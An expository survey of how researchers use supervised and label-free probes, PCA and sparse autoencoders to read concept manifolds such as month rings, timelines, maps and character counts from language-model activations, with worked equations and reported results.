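# Label-free and supervised probes for reading learned representations

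## What a probe reads, and what counts as a label

A probe is a small model that researchers fit to the internal activity of a trained neural network to recover something the network represents, such as the year a song came out, a compass heading, or whether a statement is true. The network stays frozen while the probe is fit. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, used the word for readouts from image classifiers and compared them to thermometers measuring the temperature at many locations at once. Most probes are supervised, which means researchers fit them to predict known true values for the training examples as closely as possible. Label-free probes are fit using only the structure of the activity.

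Labels limit what a probe can look for. Belinkov (2021) observed in *Probing Classifiers* that an investigator has to choose the property in advance and usually needs a dataset already annotated for it. These limits are a large part of why working without labels is appealing. Few methods avoid labels entirely, though, so to judge a readout, one has to know which steps used them.

### Activations and three ways to read them

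A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes a list of numbers for each token through a stack of layers, each of which changes the list. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. Its length is fixed, so one can treat it as a point in a space with that many dimensions. The length is 2,304 in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) examined four base models with lengths from 3,584 to 5,120.

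The simplest probe is the linear probe, which predicts w·x + b, where x is the activation, w is a list of weights of the same length and b is a constant. The weights w define a direction in the space, and the probe measures how far along that direction x lies. Moving x at right angles to w doesn't change the prediction. For a quantity such as a year, the usual method is to choose the w and b that minimise the sum of (w·x + b − y)² over the training examples, where y is the true year. For a yes-or-no property, the usual method is logistic regression, which turns w·x + b into a probability.

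Researchers often prefer linear probes because a more flexible probe can memorise its training data. Belinkov describes a control in which Hewitt and Liang randomised the labels and refitted the same kinds of probe. The gap between scores on real and random labels tended to be large for linear probes and small for non-linear ones, so a high score from a non-linear probe may reflect the probe more than the network.

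Principal component analysis (PCA) has no target variable. It subtracts the mean from a set of activations and finds the direction along which they spread out most, then the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to it, and so on. Plotting the activations along the first two or three components gives a picture of data with too many dimensions to plot directly, though the directions with the most spread may not be the interesting ones.

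A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained, also without labels, to rebuild activations from a large dictionary of directions while using only a few of them at a time. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) gives a form that computes a code z = ReLU(xW) from an activation x, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and rebuilds the activation as zD, where the rows of D are the dictionary directions. Training minimises ‖x − zD‖² + λR(z), where the first term is the rebuilding error and R penalises codes with many active entries. Researchers call each entry of the code a feature and hope it corresponds to something a person can recognise.

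### Twelve months on a ring

Suppose that a network places the months of the year on a ring. Take two perpendicular directions u and v in the 2,304-dimensional activation space, a centre c and a radius r, and let month number m sit at

c + r·[cos(2πm/12)·u + sin(2πm/12)·v].

December then lies next to January and opposite June. Language models contain rings of roughly this kind for months and weekdays. Three different dimensions are easy to confuse in this example. The ring is one-dimensional because one number, the angle, fixes a position on it. The plane that holds the ring has two dimensions, and the space around the plane has 2,304.

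*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) defines a concept as a set of values with a notion of which values are near each other. A network represents the concept if it assigns each value its own point in activation space. If the assignment is also continuous, so that the point moves without jumps as the value changes, the points form a representation manifold. Under mild conditions, the manifold has the same topology as the concept, so a stretch of time gives a curve, the calendar gives a loop, and a map gives a sheet. Bhalla and colleagues call the word "manifold" partly convention and partly hope, because nobody has established that real activations meet the strict mathematical definition. For example, the twelve months give only twelve points, and the loop through them is an idealisation.

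Real manifolds also tend to extend beyond two dimensions. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) plots month and weekday activations from Mistral 7B in three dimensions, and the rings rise and fall along a third component that earlier flat plots had hidden. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme case in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, which represents how many characters it has written since the last line break. Although the count is a single number, the curve that represents it takes six dimensions to capture 95% of its variance.

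A plausible reason for a network to use six dimensions for one number is that linear operations can then extract more about it. Such operations carry much of the information from one layer to the next. If the months lie on a flat ring, a straight line cuts the ring into two arcs, so a linear readout with a threshold can separate winter from summer but not the months with 31 days from the others. Bending the ring through further dimensions makes more such divisions possible. Modell and colleagues make this argument for a quantity on an interval, where a path through p + 2 dimensions is enough for linear projections to compute any polynomial of order p.

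The ring shape may come from the statistics of text. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) starts with word embeddings, an older and simpler technique that gives each word one fixed vector based on the words that appear near it. These vectors approximately encode the strongest patterns in a table whose entry for two words is log(Pᵢⱼ/PᵢPⱼ), which measures how much more often the words occur together than by chance. If the entry for two months depends only on the interval between them, each row of the months' table is the row above it shifted by one place. The principal components of any such table are sines and cosines, in pairs of equal strength. When co-occurrence falls off smoothly with the interval, the strongest pair is the slowest, which completes one cycle per year, and plotting its sine against its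 cosine draws a circle. Faster pairs add the ripples. If the fall-off is exponential, the pair with n cycles per year has amplitude proportional to √(2σ/(1 + σ²π²n²)), where σ sets how slowly co-occurrence declines.

The predicted shapes matched both embeddings trained on Wikipedia and activations from Gemma 2 2B. The shapes persisted even after every co-occurrence between two months was deleted, because words such as "ski" and "beach" also carry information about the season. The proof covers only word embeddings, and one of its assumptions, that the table has no negative eigenvalues, fails on real text. This makes the predicted absolute size of the components inaccurate, though apparently not their relative sizes. Karkada and colleagues also had to leave out May when computing the components for the Wikipedia embeddings, because "may" is a verb too.

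### Superposition

An activation for the word "March" in a sentence carries much besides the month: the language, the grammar, the topic. On the hypothesis of superposition these contributions simply add. In Modell's notation,

x = φ₁(z₁) + φ₂(z₂) + … + η(ξ),

where z₁ might be the month and φ₁(z₁) its point on the ring, z₂ another concept, and η(ξ) everything else. The word often carries a further implication, that a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed how this can happen in miniature networks. Their model, as *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) restates it, squeezes a list f of M features into N < M numbers by x = Wf and recovers them by ReLU(Wᵀx + b). The features share space, at the price of some interference. This works tolerably when few features are active at a time. Elhage and colleagues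 expected superposition itself to carry over to real networks and were much less sure about the particular geometry they saw.

Superposition affects the three methods differently. A supervised linear probe can be trained to find a direction in which the month varies and the other contributions mostly cancel. PCA doesn't use labels, and in ordinary text the months may account for a tiny part of the total variance, so researchers narrow the inputs first. For Gemma, Karkada and colleagues used the prompt "The month of the year is" followed by each month in turn, so that little else could vary. A sparse autoencoder can separate the months from other content in ordinary text, but Bhalla and colleagues found that it usually splits a manifold across many features, each responding to one part of it.

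### Where labels enter a readout

When a researcher has recorded activations for a few thousand sentences about months and wants to read the month from them, true values can enter the work in five places.

Labels are most obviously used in fitting a supervised probe, where they determine the weights. PCA and the sparse autoencoder are fit without labels, but labels can still affect their results through data preparation. Gurnee and colleagues ran PCA on 150 averages, one for each character count from 1 to 150. PCA had no target, but they grouped the data by the true count, and averaging removed most of the variation unrelated to it.

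Labels may also guide the choice of layer or components. Tsatsos, who trained probes to detect harmful requests, tried every layer and kept the one that best separated labelled safe and unsafe prompts within the training data, which is proper practice for a supervised probe. But if someone fits a label-free readout at all 26 layers of Gemma and presents the layer that agrees best with the calendar, the calendar has served as a label in choosing the layer. Judgement can introduce outside knowledge in a similar but less visible way. In their analysis of American states, Karkada and colleagues dropped Gemma's first component because it tracked whether a state's name had two tokens, as "New York" does. The decision was sensible, but it required knowing what the component should have shown.

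A label-free fit can put the twelve months in order around a ring, but it cannot determine which position is January or whether the year runs clockwise, so 24 assignments fit equally well. Identifying January reduces these to two. Identifying February as well settles the direction, but July would not, because it sits opposite January either way. Using a few labels like this after a label-free fit is called anchoring. An open curve needs less anchoring because the only uncertainty is which end comes first, although converting positions into years also requires a scale.

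The researcher must also name the variable. Twelve evenly spaced clusters on a ring could represent months, signs of the zodiac or hours on a clock face, because all three can have the same geometry. A supervised probe requires the name at the start, but with a label-free probe the researcher can choose it afterwards by looking at which inputs fall in each cluster, unless a template such as Gemma's month prompt already determines the variable.

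Scoring comes last, and compares the finished readout with the true values. A method still counts as label-free if it is scored only once, at the end, but a researcher who scores twenty variants and keeps the best is again using labels to choose components.

In the strict sense, a label-free method can use true values for naming and scoring, but not for fitting, choosing the layer and components, or setting the orientation. Much published work falls between this and full supervision. Modell and colleagues ordered the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2 small by building a graph that linked each activation to its ten nearest neighbours, then measuring distances along the links. The graph contained no dates, and its order matched the real one almost perfectly (a Spearman rank correlation above 0.99). The fit was therefore label-free, but they used labels to select the inputs, keeping only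 tokens that name those years, and to anchor the order, measuring distances from the average activation for 1900.

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, combined label-free and supervised methods more thoroughly. They grouped the directions of a sparse autoencoder by similarity, without labels, and found a group in which the weekdays formed a ring. They then picked that group's second and third components, because the ring showed most clearly there, and coloured the points by weekday. Finding this plane relied little on labels, but to alter the model's position on the ring, they fitted a fully supervised probe from the plane to the sine and cosine of the true weekday.

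### Presence, shape and use

A successful readout can support three claims, which need different evidence. The weakest is that the information is present. Alain and Bengio designed their probes to test this claim, and one of their own experiments shows that a probe can succeed even when the network has learned nothing. On images of handwritten digits, a probe on an untrained network with random weights cut the error from 8% to 2%. The information was already in the images, and the random layers happened to make it easier to read. A successful fit is even weaker evidence when there are few examples. A linear probe trained on twelve monthly activations, each with 2,304 coordinates, can in general match any twelve target values exactly, even shuffled ones, so only performance on fresh data counts.

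A linear probe's accuracy is not enough to establish the shape of a representation. Gurnee and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the character count along a twisting curve in six dimensions, yet a linear probe predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, meaning that it accounted for 98.5% of the variance. A linear probe can read a position on a curve accurately without revealing the curve, just as a vertical ruler can measure the height of a point on a spiral staircase without showing that the staircase turns.

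A probe can read a property that the network doesn't use, because the probe is trained separately and plays no part in the network's computation. GPT-2 has rings for weekdays and months, yet when Engels and colleagues asked it questions such as which month comes four months after January, it answered 10 of 144 correctly, slightly fewer than uniform guessing among the months would give, while Llama 3 8B answered 143 correctly. To show that a network uses a property, researchers have to change the relevant part of the activation and observe the effect on the output. Gurnee and colleagues did this by deleting the subspace for the character count, and saw a large effect only where the next token was a line break. Belinkov reports work by Elazar and colleagues in which removing a property that probes read well did not necessarily do much damage to a language model's predictions. The co-occurrence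 account gives a further reason for caution about rings, since the same ring appears in word embeddings, which are fixed lists of vectors with no later layers to use it.

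## Supervised probes for a position on a manifold

Every supervised probe for a position is fitted to a set of activations, each labeled with the true value. Researchers can train the probe to predict the value itself, pick it from a list, reproduce the distances between values, or predict functions of the value that are learned during fitting. This choice of target limits which shapes the probe can reveal.

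### Regression on the value

The simplest target is the number itself. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, used it to look for a map and a timeline inside Llama 2, a family of open models from Meta. They collected names of places with known coordinates, and names of people, artworks and news headlines with known dates. They ran each name through the model, kept the activation at its last token, and fitted a separate probe at every layer. With the activations as the rows of a matrix A, and the dates or coordinates in Y, the weights are

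Ŵ = argmin ‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖² = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY.

This is ridge regression, which adds a penalty on large weights to ordinary least squares. Without the penalty, the probe could memorise much of its training data, because it has 4,096 weights per output in the smallest Llama 2 model and 8,192 in the largest. Gurnee and Tegmark set the penalty's strength, λ, by cross-validation, leaving out one training example at a time and predicting it from the rest.

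The probe returns one number per name, or two for a place. It relies on the activations moving along some direction in proportion to the value. The probe still works if the manifold also bends in other directions, as the character-count manifold does. A ring doesn't meet this condition, because the number keeps increasing around the ring while the position along any direction in its plane rises and falls. When a quantity runs evenly once around a flat ring, the best linear prediction of its raw number accounts for only 6/π², or 61%, of the variance. For rings, researchers can instead use a sine-cosine probe, which predicts the two coordinates of the angle.

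The table gives results for Llama 2 70B, the largest model, on names not used to fit the probe. The error columns show the share of all names whose predicted positions are closer to the true point than the right name's predicted position is, so guessing would give 0.5. For the last column, the probe was fitted without any examples from the country, state, borough, century, decade or year being tested.

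| Names and target | Number of names | R², linear probe | R², non-linear probe | Error | Error, block held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places, coordinates | 39,585 | 0.911 | 0.926 | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| US places, coordinates | 29,997 | 0.864 | 0.869 | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York City places, coordinates | 19,838 | 0.359 | 0.312 | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures, year of death | 37,539 | 0.835 | 0.839 | 0.115 | 0.119 |
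| Songs, films and books, release date | 31,321 | 0.885 | 0.884 | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| News headlines, publication date | 28,389 | 0.746 | 0.739 | 0.182 | 0.200 |

The non-linear probe, which had a hidden layer of 256 units, performed barely better than the linear one. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as strong evidence that the models represent space and time linearly, or at least that a linear probe can decode them. The weaker claim is safer, because a linear probe would also do nearly as well as a non-linear one on the twisting curve for the character count.

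Probe scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Adding a request for the coordinates to the prompt made almost no difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores. A headline's date was easier to read at a full stop added after the headline than at its last word, so a weak result can mean that the researcher probed the wrong token.

A high score can also come from geometry that the labels supplied. Suppose a model stores only which country each place is in, with a separate direction for every country. A regression can weight each direction by the country's latitude, add them up, and put every place at the centre of its country. The resulting map would be fairly accurate even though the model doesn't store where any country is. Gurnee and Tegmark raised this objection themselves and tested it by holding out whole blocks of data. The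 error for a held-out country more than doubled but stayed far below 0.5. The probe placed held-out countries and states in roughly the right direction but at the wrong spot.

Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model has its own coordinates and that the probe memorises how to convert them into latitude and longitude. They concede that a hierarchy of yes-or-no features could produce the same result if the features cut across national borders. The date probes lost much less, but their test is easier because most missing centuries have neighbours on both sides and a straight line can interpolate between them.

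In another check, they projected the activations onto their largest principal components before fitting, which reduced the number of weights in the probe by a factor of 100 or 1,000. As they added components, the predictions were soon in the right order, while R², which depends on the actual values, improved more slowly. This again suggests that the order comes from the model and that the probe uses much of its capacity to convert to human units.

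### A bank of classifiers

Regression predicted the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku but did not show that the count lies on a twisting curve. Gurnee and colleagues also used a probe that treats each count from 1 to 150 as a separate category. For the text, they removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and rewrapped it to widths of 15, 20 and so on up to 150 characters. The probe has a weight vector p_c for each count c and uses the softmax function to turn the scores p_c·x into probabilities, exp(p_c·x) / Σⱼ exp(pⱼ·x). These probabilities also indicate how certain the prediction is.

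After layer 1, the bank had a root-mean-square error of 5 characters. Regression was about as accurate, since an R² of 0.985 for counts between 1 and 150 implies errors of about 4 or 5 characters, depending on how often each count occurs. The bank's advantage is that its training doesn't use the order of the counts. If the true count is 42, training penalises probability placed on 43 just as much as probability placed on 140. So when the weight vectors for 42 and 43 are similar, the similarity comes from the activations.

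The 150 weight vectors were closely related, with six principal components capturing 82% of their variance. Each classifier responded most strongly near its own count, over a range that widened as the counts grew. Further away, the response fell and then partly recovered, so a plot of classifiers against counts shows two faint stripes on each side of the main diagonal. Gurnee and colleagues call this ringing, after the ripples around a sharp peak in signal processing.

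The paper attributes ringing to fitting many positions into few dimensions. In 150 dimensions, 150 unit vectors can easily form a loop in which each is similar to its near neighbours and at right angles to all the rest. The best five-dimensional approximation keeps only the slowest waves in the pattern of similarity, and a few slow waves can't add up to one narrow peak with zero everywhere else. Their sum overshoots, so vectors a moderate distance apart point partly away from each other, and vectors further apart point partly towards each other again. The average activations for each count and the directions in a sparse dictionary show similar stripes, so the classifiers aren't the source of the pattern.

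*Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026), from the technology company T-Tech, reports a partial replication in seven open models. T-Tech wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and fitted linear regressions rather than banks of classifiers, so the results concern how readable the count is and how the averages for each count are arranged. R² at the best layer ranged from 0.363 in GPT-2 to 0.868 in Gemma 2 9B. In every model but GPT-2, three components captured at least 93.9% of the variance of the averages, compared with six components for 95% in Claude. The best layer was never among the first two, and in Gemma 3 4B it was layer 18. These differences may be partly due to the use of a single line width.

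The replication also shows that a probe's score can track a model's skill only loosely. Pythia 160M had a slightly higher R² than the larger Pythia 410M (0.744 against 0.724), but it predicted only 36.1% of line breaks correctly, while Pythia 410M predicted 63.8%. Gemma 3 4B had an R² of only 0.491, although the Gemma 3 models predicted between 63.9% and 75.1% of breaks correctly and three components held 98.2% of the variance of Gemma 3 4B's averages. A low R² for the raw count is therefore poor evidence that a model doesn't represent the count.

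Yocum, Allen and colleagues (2026) generalize banks of this kind in *Neural Manifold Geometry Encodes Feature Fields*. Their linear field probe gives each point z of a space its own weight vector Ψ(z) and reads the activation x by taking its inner product with Ψ(z). As z moves along an interval or around a ring, Ψ(z) traces a curve in activation space. They prove that the geometry of this embedding fully determines which functions of z the probe can represent linearly. For example, if the vectors lie on a flat ring, the probe can represent only mixtures of one sine and one cosine.

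Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, tried linear field probes on Llama 3.2 1B. They gave the model long lists of whole numbers drawn at random from a normal distribution. After about a hundred numbers, its predictions for the next one resembled that distribution. The researchers then trained a classifier at each layer to tell apart nine possible means, from 300 to 700 in steps of 50, with the standard deviation fixed at 100. Accuracy on held-out activations rose from 0.87 at layer 0 to 0.99 at layer 15.

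Three further properties suggested a continuous field instead of nine unrelated categories. Weight vectors for neighbouring means were similar. The vector for a mean of 350 could be estimated from those for 300 and 400 without retraining. A probe trained to separate 300 from 350 also worked on nearby pairs, but was less accurate on more distant ones. If the representations lay on a straight line, one direction would separate every pair, given a suitable threshold, so the drop in accuracy suggests that they lie on a curve.

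Sarfati and colleagues stress that the weight vectors show which directions help to tell the means apart, and that the activations can lie somewhere other than on the curve these vectors trace. A good classifier avoids directions in which other content varies a lot, even if the manifold runs along them. To see the manifold itself, one has to look at the activations, for instance by averaging them for each value.

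### Scoring rival shapes

A bank of classifiers leaves the shape open, but it doesn't say whether a circle fits better than a line. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, turn that comparison into a score. The researcher states each candidate shape as a rule for the distance d(yᵢ, yⱼ) between two labels. The method then looks for a linear projection W of the activations into a few dimensions, usually three, that reproduces those distances. It minimises

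Σ (‖W(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖² − d(yᵢ, yⱼ)²)²,

where the sum runs over all pairs of examples.

For a line, the distance is |yᵢ − yⱼ|. For a circle, they scale the dates so that the year runs from 0 to 1. The distance between two dates that differ by δ is then 2 sin(π·min(δ, 1 − δ)), the straight-line distance between two points on a circle of radius 1. Dates half a year apart are 2 units apart, dates three months apart are 1.41 units apart, and 31 December is next to 1 January. For clusters, the distance is 0 between equal labels and 1 between different labels. There are also rules for a semicircle, a ring of discrete steps, and logarithmic versions of the line and semicircle.

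Each candidate yields a projection and a score called stress, which Tiblias and colleagues compute on examples left out of the fit:

S = Σ (‖Wxᵢ − Wxⱼ‖ − dᵢⱼ)² / Σ dᵢⱼ².

Lower stress means that the projected distances match the hypothesis better. Dividing by the squared distances puts different shapes on a common scale.

In their main tests, Tiblias and colleagues used invented sentences about three people and when each did something, followed by a cue such as "The first person that took a bus was". At the end of the prompt, calendar dates fitted a circle best in all the instruction-tuned models. When the cue asked who was born in a particular season, with the same sentences before it, clusters fitted best. Durations from one day to four years fitted a logarithmic line, though they point out that their labels were also spaced logarithmically, so the compression may be an artefact of the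 data. For cities around the world, a sphere fitted slightly better than flatter arrangements. On the scale −log S, where higher is better, Llama 3.2 3B scored 2.285 for the sphere and 2.118 for the next best shape.

Such narrow margins were common. Even repeated cross-validation left ties, and Tiblias and colleagues needed 500 rounds of resampling to pick a winner for each task. They suggest that models may build several valid representations of the same thing. A simpler possibility is that one manifold has different shapes when projected in different ways. Projecting a semicircle onto its diameter gives a line, though with unevenly spaced points, and a curve in six dimensions has many more possible projections. Because W can discard any direction that doesn't help reduce stress, low stress shows only that some projection of the activations has the hypothesised shape.

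Stress also ranks only the candidate shapes tested, so one of the seven would come first even if all were wrong. Shuffling the labels raised stress sharply, which rules out the crudest kind of overfitting but doesn't show that any of the candidates is correct.

### Fitting the target along with the weights

Modell's Manifold Probe doesn't require a list of shapes. It starts from the superposition equation, with every concept but one folded into η(ξ):

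x = φ(z) + η(ξ).

The manifold can always be written as

φ(z) = u₁f₁(z) + … + u_d f_d(z),

where the u's are directions in activation space and the f's are functions of the value, which Modell calls features. (They are different from the features of a sparse autoencoder.) For a flat ring of months, d is 2, and the two features are a cosine and a sine. Ordinary regression fixes one feature, f(z) = z, and looks for weights that predict it. The Manifold Probe looks for the feature and the weights together, by minimising

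Σᵢ (f(zᵢ) − w·xᵢ − b)² + λ_w‖w‖² + λ_f ∫ f″(z)² dz.

The first term is small when a linear readout can predict the feature, and the second is a ridge penalty. The third penalises the squared second derivative of f, which discourages sharp bends. Without it, a flexible f could fit noise in the training data. The fit also requires f to have mean zero and variance one over the training examples, because otherwise f = 0 with w = 0 would be a perfect solution. Each new feature must be uncorrelated with the ones already found.

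The problem has an exact solution. Modell writes f as a weighted sum of smooth bumps called cubic B-splines, so f(z) = β·h(z), where h lists the bumps and β their weights. Let H hold the centred values of the bumps for all n training examples, and X the centred activations. For any fixed β, the best w is the ridge solution (XᵀX + λ_w I)⁻¹XᵀHβ. Substituting it back leaves an expression in β alone, βᵀMβ, with

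M = Hᵀ(I − A)H + λ_f S and A = X(XᵀX + λ_w I)⁻¹Xᵀ.

The matrix A converts a list of target values into the ridge predictions for them, which makes I − A the part that the prediction misses. S expresses the smoothness penalty in terms of β. With Σ = HᵀH/n, the requirement of unit variance becomes βᵀΣβ = 1, and the minimum under that constraint solves the generalized eigenvalue problem

Mβ = νΣβ.

The eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue ν gives the most predictable feature, the one with the next smallest gives the second most predictable, and so on. In practice, Modell prefers an equivalent routine that alternates between fitting w to the current feature and refitting the feature to the resulting predictions. This routine makes it easy to choose both penalties from the data separately for each feature.

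For each feature, a second stage recovers the direction û in which activations move as the feature grows, by averaging f(zᵢ)(xᵢ − x̄) over the training examples. This direction generally differs from w, because w also has to avoid interference from other content. The probe returns a smooth curve or sheet φ̂(z) in activation space and a linear map that estimates the position of any new activation on that curve or sheet. The data determine how the curve or sheet bends, but the probe assumes that the concept's space is, for example, an interval or a rectangle, that the features are smooth, and that the rest of the activation is independent of the concept.

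Modell applied the probe to Llama 2 7B with two of Gurnee and Tegmark's collections. After filtering, these contained 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020, and 17,381 places in the mainland United States. Modell trained the probe on half of each collection and tested it on the other half. At every layer, the most predictable feature of time was very nearly the year itself, and its test R² closely followed that of ridge regression on the year. Gurnee and Tegmark had reported an R² of 0.788 for the same model and almost the same works. In this case ridge regression had already found the best single readout, and the new probe added features that ridge regression could not find.

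To interpret these features, Modell rotated the top five at layer 16, the middle of the network, so that each was close to zero over most of the range. The rotated features roughly separated the decades, with test R² values of 0.44, 0.42, 0.39, 0.37 and 0.34. Rotation redistributes predictability among the features but leaves the total nearly unchanged, so the five original features should also average about 0.39. If the year itself scores near 0.79, the other four average only about 0.3. The bends in the time manifold can thus be predicted well above chance, but only weakly for any single title. Adding points from the fitted curve to the activations also shifted the release years that the model gave, which is a different kind of evidence from the R² values.

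For places, the best feature was more predictable than either latitude or longitude, so the usual map axes aren't the easiest features to read from the model. When Modell rotated the top 32 features, many of the rotated features picked out individual states. This is consistent with the worry that a model might store memberships and not positions, but doesn't confirm it. The rotation is designed to find features that are near zero almost everywhere, and a sheet that bends through 32 dimensions can have many such features. At this level of detail, a bent map and a set of overlapping regions may describe the same activations equally well.

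### What the labels buy and what they cost

The main return on labels is the ability to isolate one concept from everything added to it. Under the superposition equation, a linear readout gives

w·x = w·φ(z) + w·η(ξ).

Fitting to labels can give a w for which the last term nearly cancels, even when η(ξ) is much larger than φ(z). PCA can't do this because it doesn't use labels. In Gurnee and Tegmark's data, the first several components separated types of entity, and the probes needed further components to predict place and time.

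In *Linear Readout of Neural Manifolds with Continuous Variables*, Slatton, Chou and Chung (2026) work out how difficult this cancellation is. They consider P values of a variable in a space of N dimensions. Each value has a cloud of activations that differ in other respects, and a good readout must give nearly the same answer across each cloud. They define capacity as the largest ratio P/N at which some linear readout keeps every error within a chosen tolerance. If each cloud shrinks to a point and the tolerance is zero, the capacity is 1, because a linear readout can fit any labels on up to N independent points. Capacity falls as the clouds grow wider or spread through more dimensions. In recordings from monkeys looking at objects against varied backgrounds, capacity for an object's size and position rose from the raw image to later visual areas, consistent with the brain gradually separating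 these properties from the background.

The same theory explains why the probe needs many labels. Modell had about 14,750 training examples for time in a space of 4,096 dimensions, far too many for a perfect fit to be automatic. He estimates that the largest current models might need tens of thousands. When there are fewer examples, he suggests first reducing the dimension of the activations with PCA, but this may discard a concept that contributes little variance.

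Labels isolate a concept only if nothing else varies along with it. Gurnee and Tegmark found that leaving one type of work, such as books, out of training raised the error for that type in Llama 2 70B from 0.159 to 0.271. The predicted order remained good, and they attributed the higher error to an offset that arose because the types weren't evenly spread over time, so a probe could use the type of work as a clue to its date. The Manifold Probe can have the same problem, because its proof assumes that the concept is independent of the rest of the activation. If films in the sample tend to be newer than songs, the curve for time will include part of what distinguishes films from songs.

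Before fitting the probe, a researcher has to choose both the variable and the space its values lie in. For months of the year, splines on an interval put January and December at opposite ends without requiring the ends to meet, while splines on a ring force them to meet. Either choice can produce a smooth curve with a respectable score, so the researcher needs controls to test whether the curve's shape comes from the representation or from the assumed space.

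Choosing the wrong variable can be harder to notice, since the probe may still work fairly well. Gurnee and colleagues first studied line breaking with only probes and interventions, and made little progress. They later concluded that they had been training probes for quantities that the model does not represent cleanly, such as a fusion of token position and line width. They found the separate quantities, including the current character count, the line width and the characters remaining, only after turning to a sparse dictionary that they had trained without labels.

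## Finding a manifold without labels

To read a manifold without labels, a researcher first has to find it by picking out a few dimensions among thousands without specifying what they should represent. Assigning coordinates along the manifold is a separate, later step. PCA, the obvious tool for the search, often fails on ordinary text.

### Why PCA misses the ring

When the contributions to an activation vary independently, their variances add. An evenly filled flat ring of radius r contributes a variance of r²/2 along each direction in its plane, so any concept that contributes more than that along some other direction will rank above it in PCA. The ring contributes even less if its concept is rare. If one token in a thousand names a month, the months' ring contributes about r²/2,000 over the whole text. It could be in the fortieth pair of components or the four-hundredth, and you can't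 tell which from the ranking. If another concept has nearly the same variance, PCA can also return components that mix the two.

Restricting the inputs, as Karkada and colleagues did with the months of the year, removes the competition. Bhalla and colleagues filled in templates such as "They are {age} years old." and recorded the last token's activation at layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. PCA then showed a ring for weekdays (420 prompts), a line for ages (99 prompts) and a helix for years (199 prompts). Goodfire, an interpretability company, got a ring from the same model by asking it questions such as which day comes five days after Sunday.

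To build the template, though, the researcher had to suspect that weekdays form a concept, list all seven, and write a sentence in which little else varies. Restricted PCA can therefore show the shape of a concept the researcher already has in mind, but it is little help in finding an unexpected one.

Even a narrow set of prompts sometimes isn't enough to reveal a manifold. Engels and colleagues tested Mistral 7B on 49 questions of the form "Two days from Monday is". At the token for the starting day, the top two principal components showed a ring in many layers. At the final token, where the model produces its answer, they showed no obvious ring of answers, because variation in the starting day and the number of days interfered.

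To remove this interference, they predicted the activations from the starting day α and the number of days β, treating each as a set of separate categories, and subtracted the predictions. At layer 25, the answers then formed a very clear ring in the top two components of the remainder. The subtraction doesn't remove this ring because its coordinates are the cosine and sine of 2π(α + β)/7. These average to zero over the seven values of β for any fixed α, and over the seven values of α for any fixed β, so the two sets of categories can't predict them. However, the subtraction required the true values of two variables other than the answer, the starting day and the number of days.

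### Clustering a dictionary

For ordinary text, Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders. As a toy case, they first trained small ones on points spread evenly around a circle. An autoencoder with two dictionary directions used both for every point. With ten, the directions spread out around the circle, and only some were active at each point. The sparsity penalty favours this arrangement because it keeps the number of active directions low. Neighbouring directions are similar, so clustering by similarity should put all ten in one group.

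The similarity of two directions is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. For GPT-2, Engels and colleagues divided the roughly 25,000 directions of an existing layer 7 autoencoder into 1,000 clusters by spectral clustering, which cuts a network of similarities where its links are weak. For Mistral 7B, they trained their own autoencoders on more than a billion tokens, with 65,536 directions each. This was too many for spectral clustering, so they linked each direction to its two nearest neighbours, removed links with a similarity below 0.5, and treated each connected piece as a cluster. For layer 8, this produced about 2,700 clusters of 2 to 1,000 directions each.

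The next step is to run activations through the autoencoder and rebuild them from one cluster C at a time:

x̂ = Σ zᵢdᵢ, summed over the directions dᵢ in C,

where zᵢ is the code entry for direction dᵢ. Tokens for which every entry in the cluster is zero drop out. If the cluster corresponds to one concept, most of the other contributions drop out too, and PCA on what remains can show the shape. The cluster does the work of the template, since it narrows down both the tokens and the directions.

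The method almost exactly recovered two circles in a synthetic test with ten dimensions and 64 dictionary directions. The test was easy because the circles lay in perpendicular planes, the clustering was set to return two groups, and each point lay on only one circle, so the circles' contributions never added together as they do in superposition.

### Testing whether a shape is irreducible

A two-dimensional cloud of points may just be two unrelated one-dimensional quantities plotted together. Engels and colleagues call a multi-dimensional feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. Their example of independent parts is the latitude and longitude of places, and their example of parts that are never active together is dog breeds, each with its own direction. A ring should not split in either of these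 ways.

The separability index tests for independence. It is the smallest mutual information between the parts over all rotations,

S = min I(a; b), with I(a; b) = Σ p(a, b) log[p(a, b) / (p(a)p(b))].

Mutual information measures how much knowing a reveals about b, and is zero if they are independent. The test tries 1,000 angles and estimates the probabilities by counting points in a 40 by 40 grid. For a round Gaussian cloud, the true value is zero because the coordinates are independent. On a ring, S stays high because at every angle, knowing one coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the other.

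The mixture index looks for a narrow band that holds many of the points:

M = max over v and c of P(|v·f + c| < ε√E[(v·f + c)²]),

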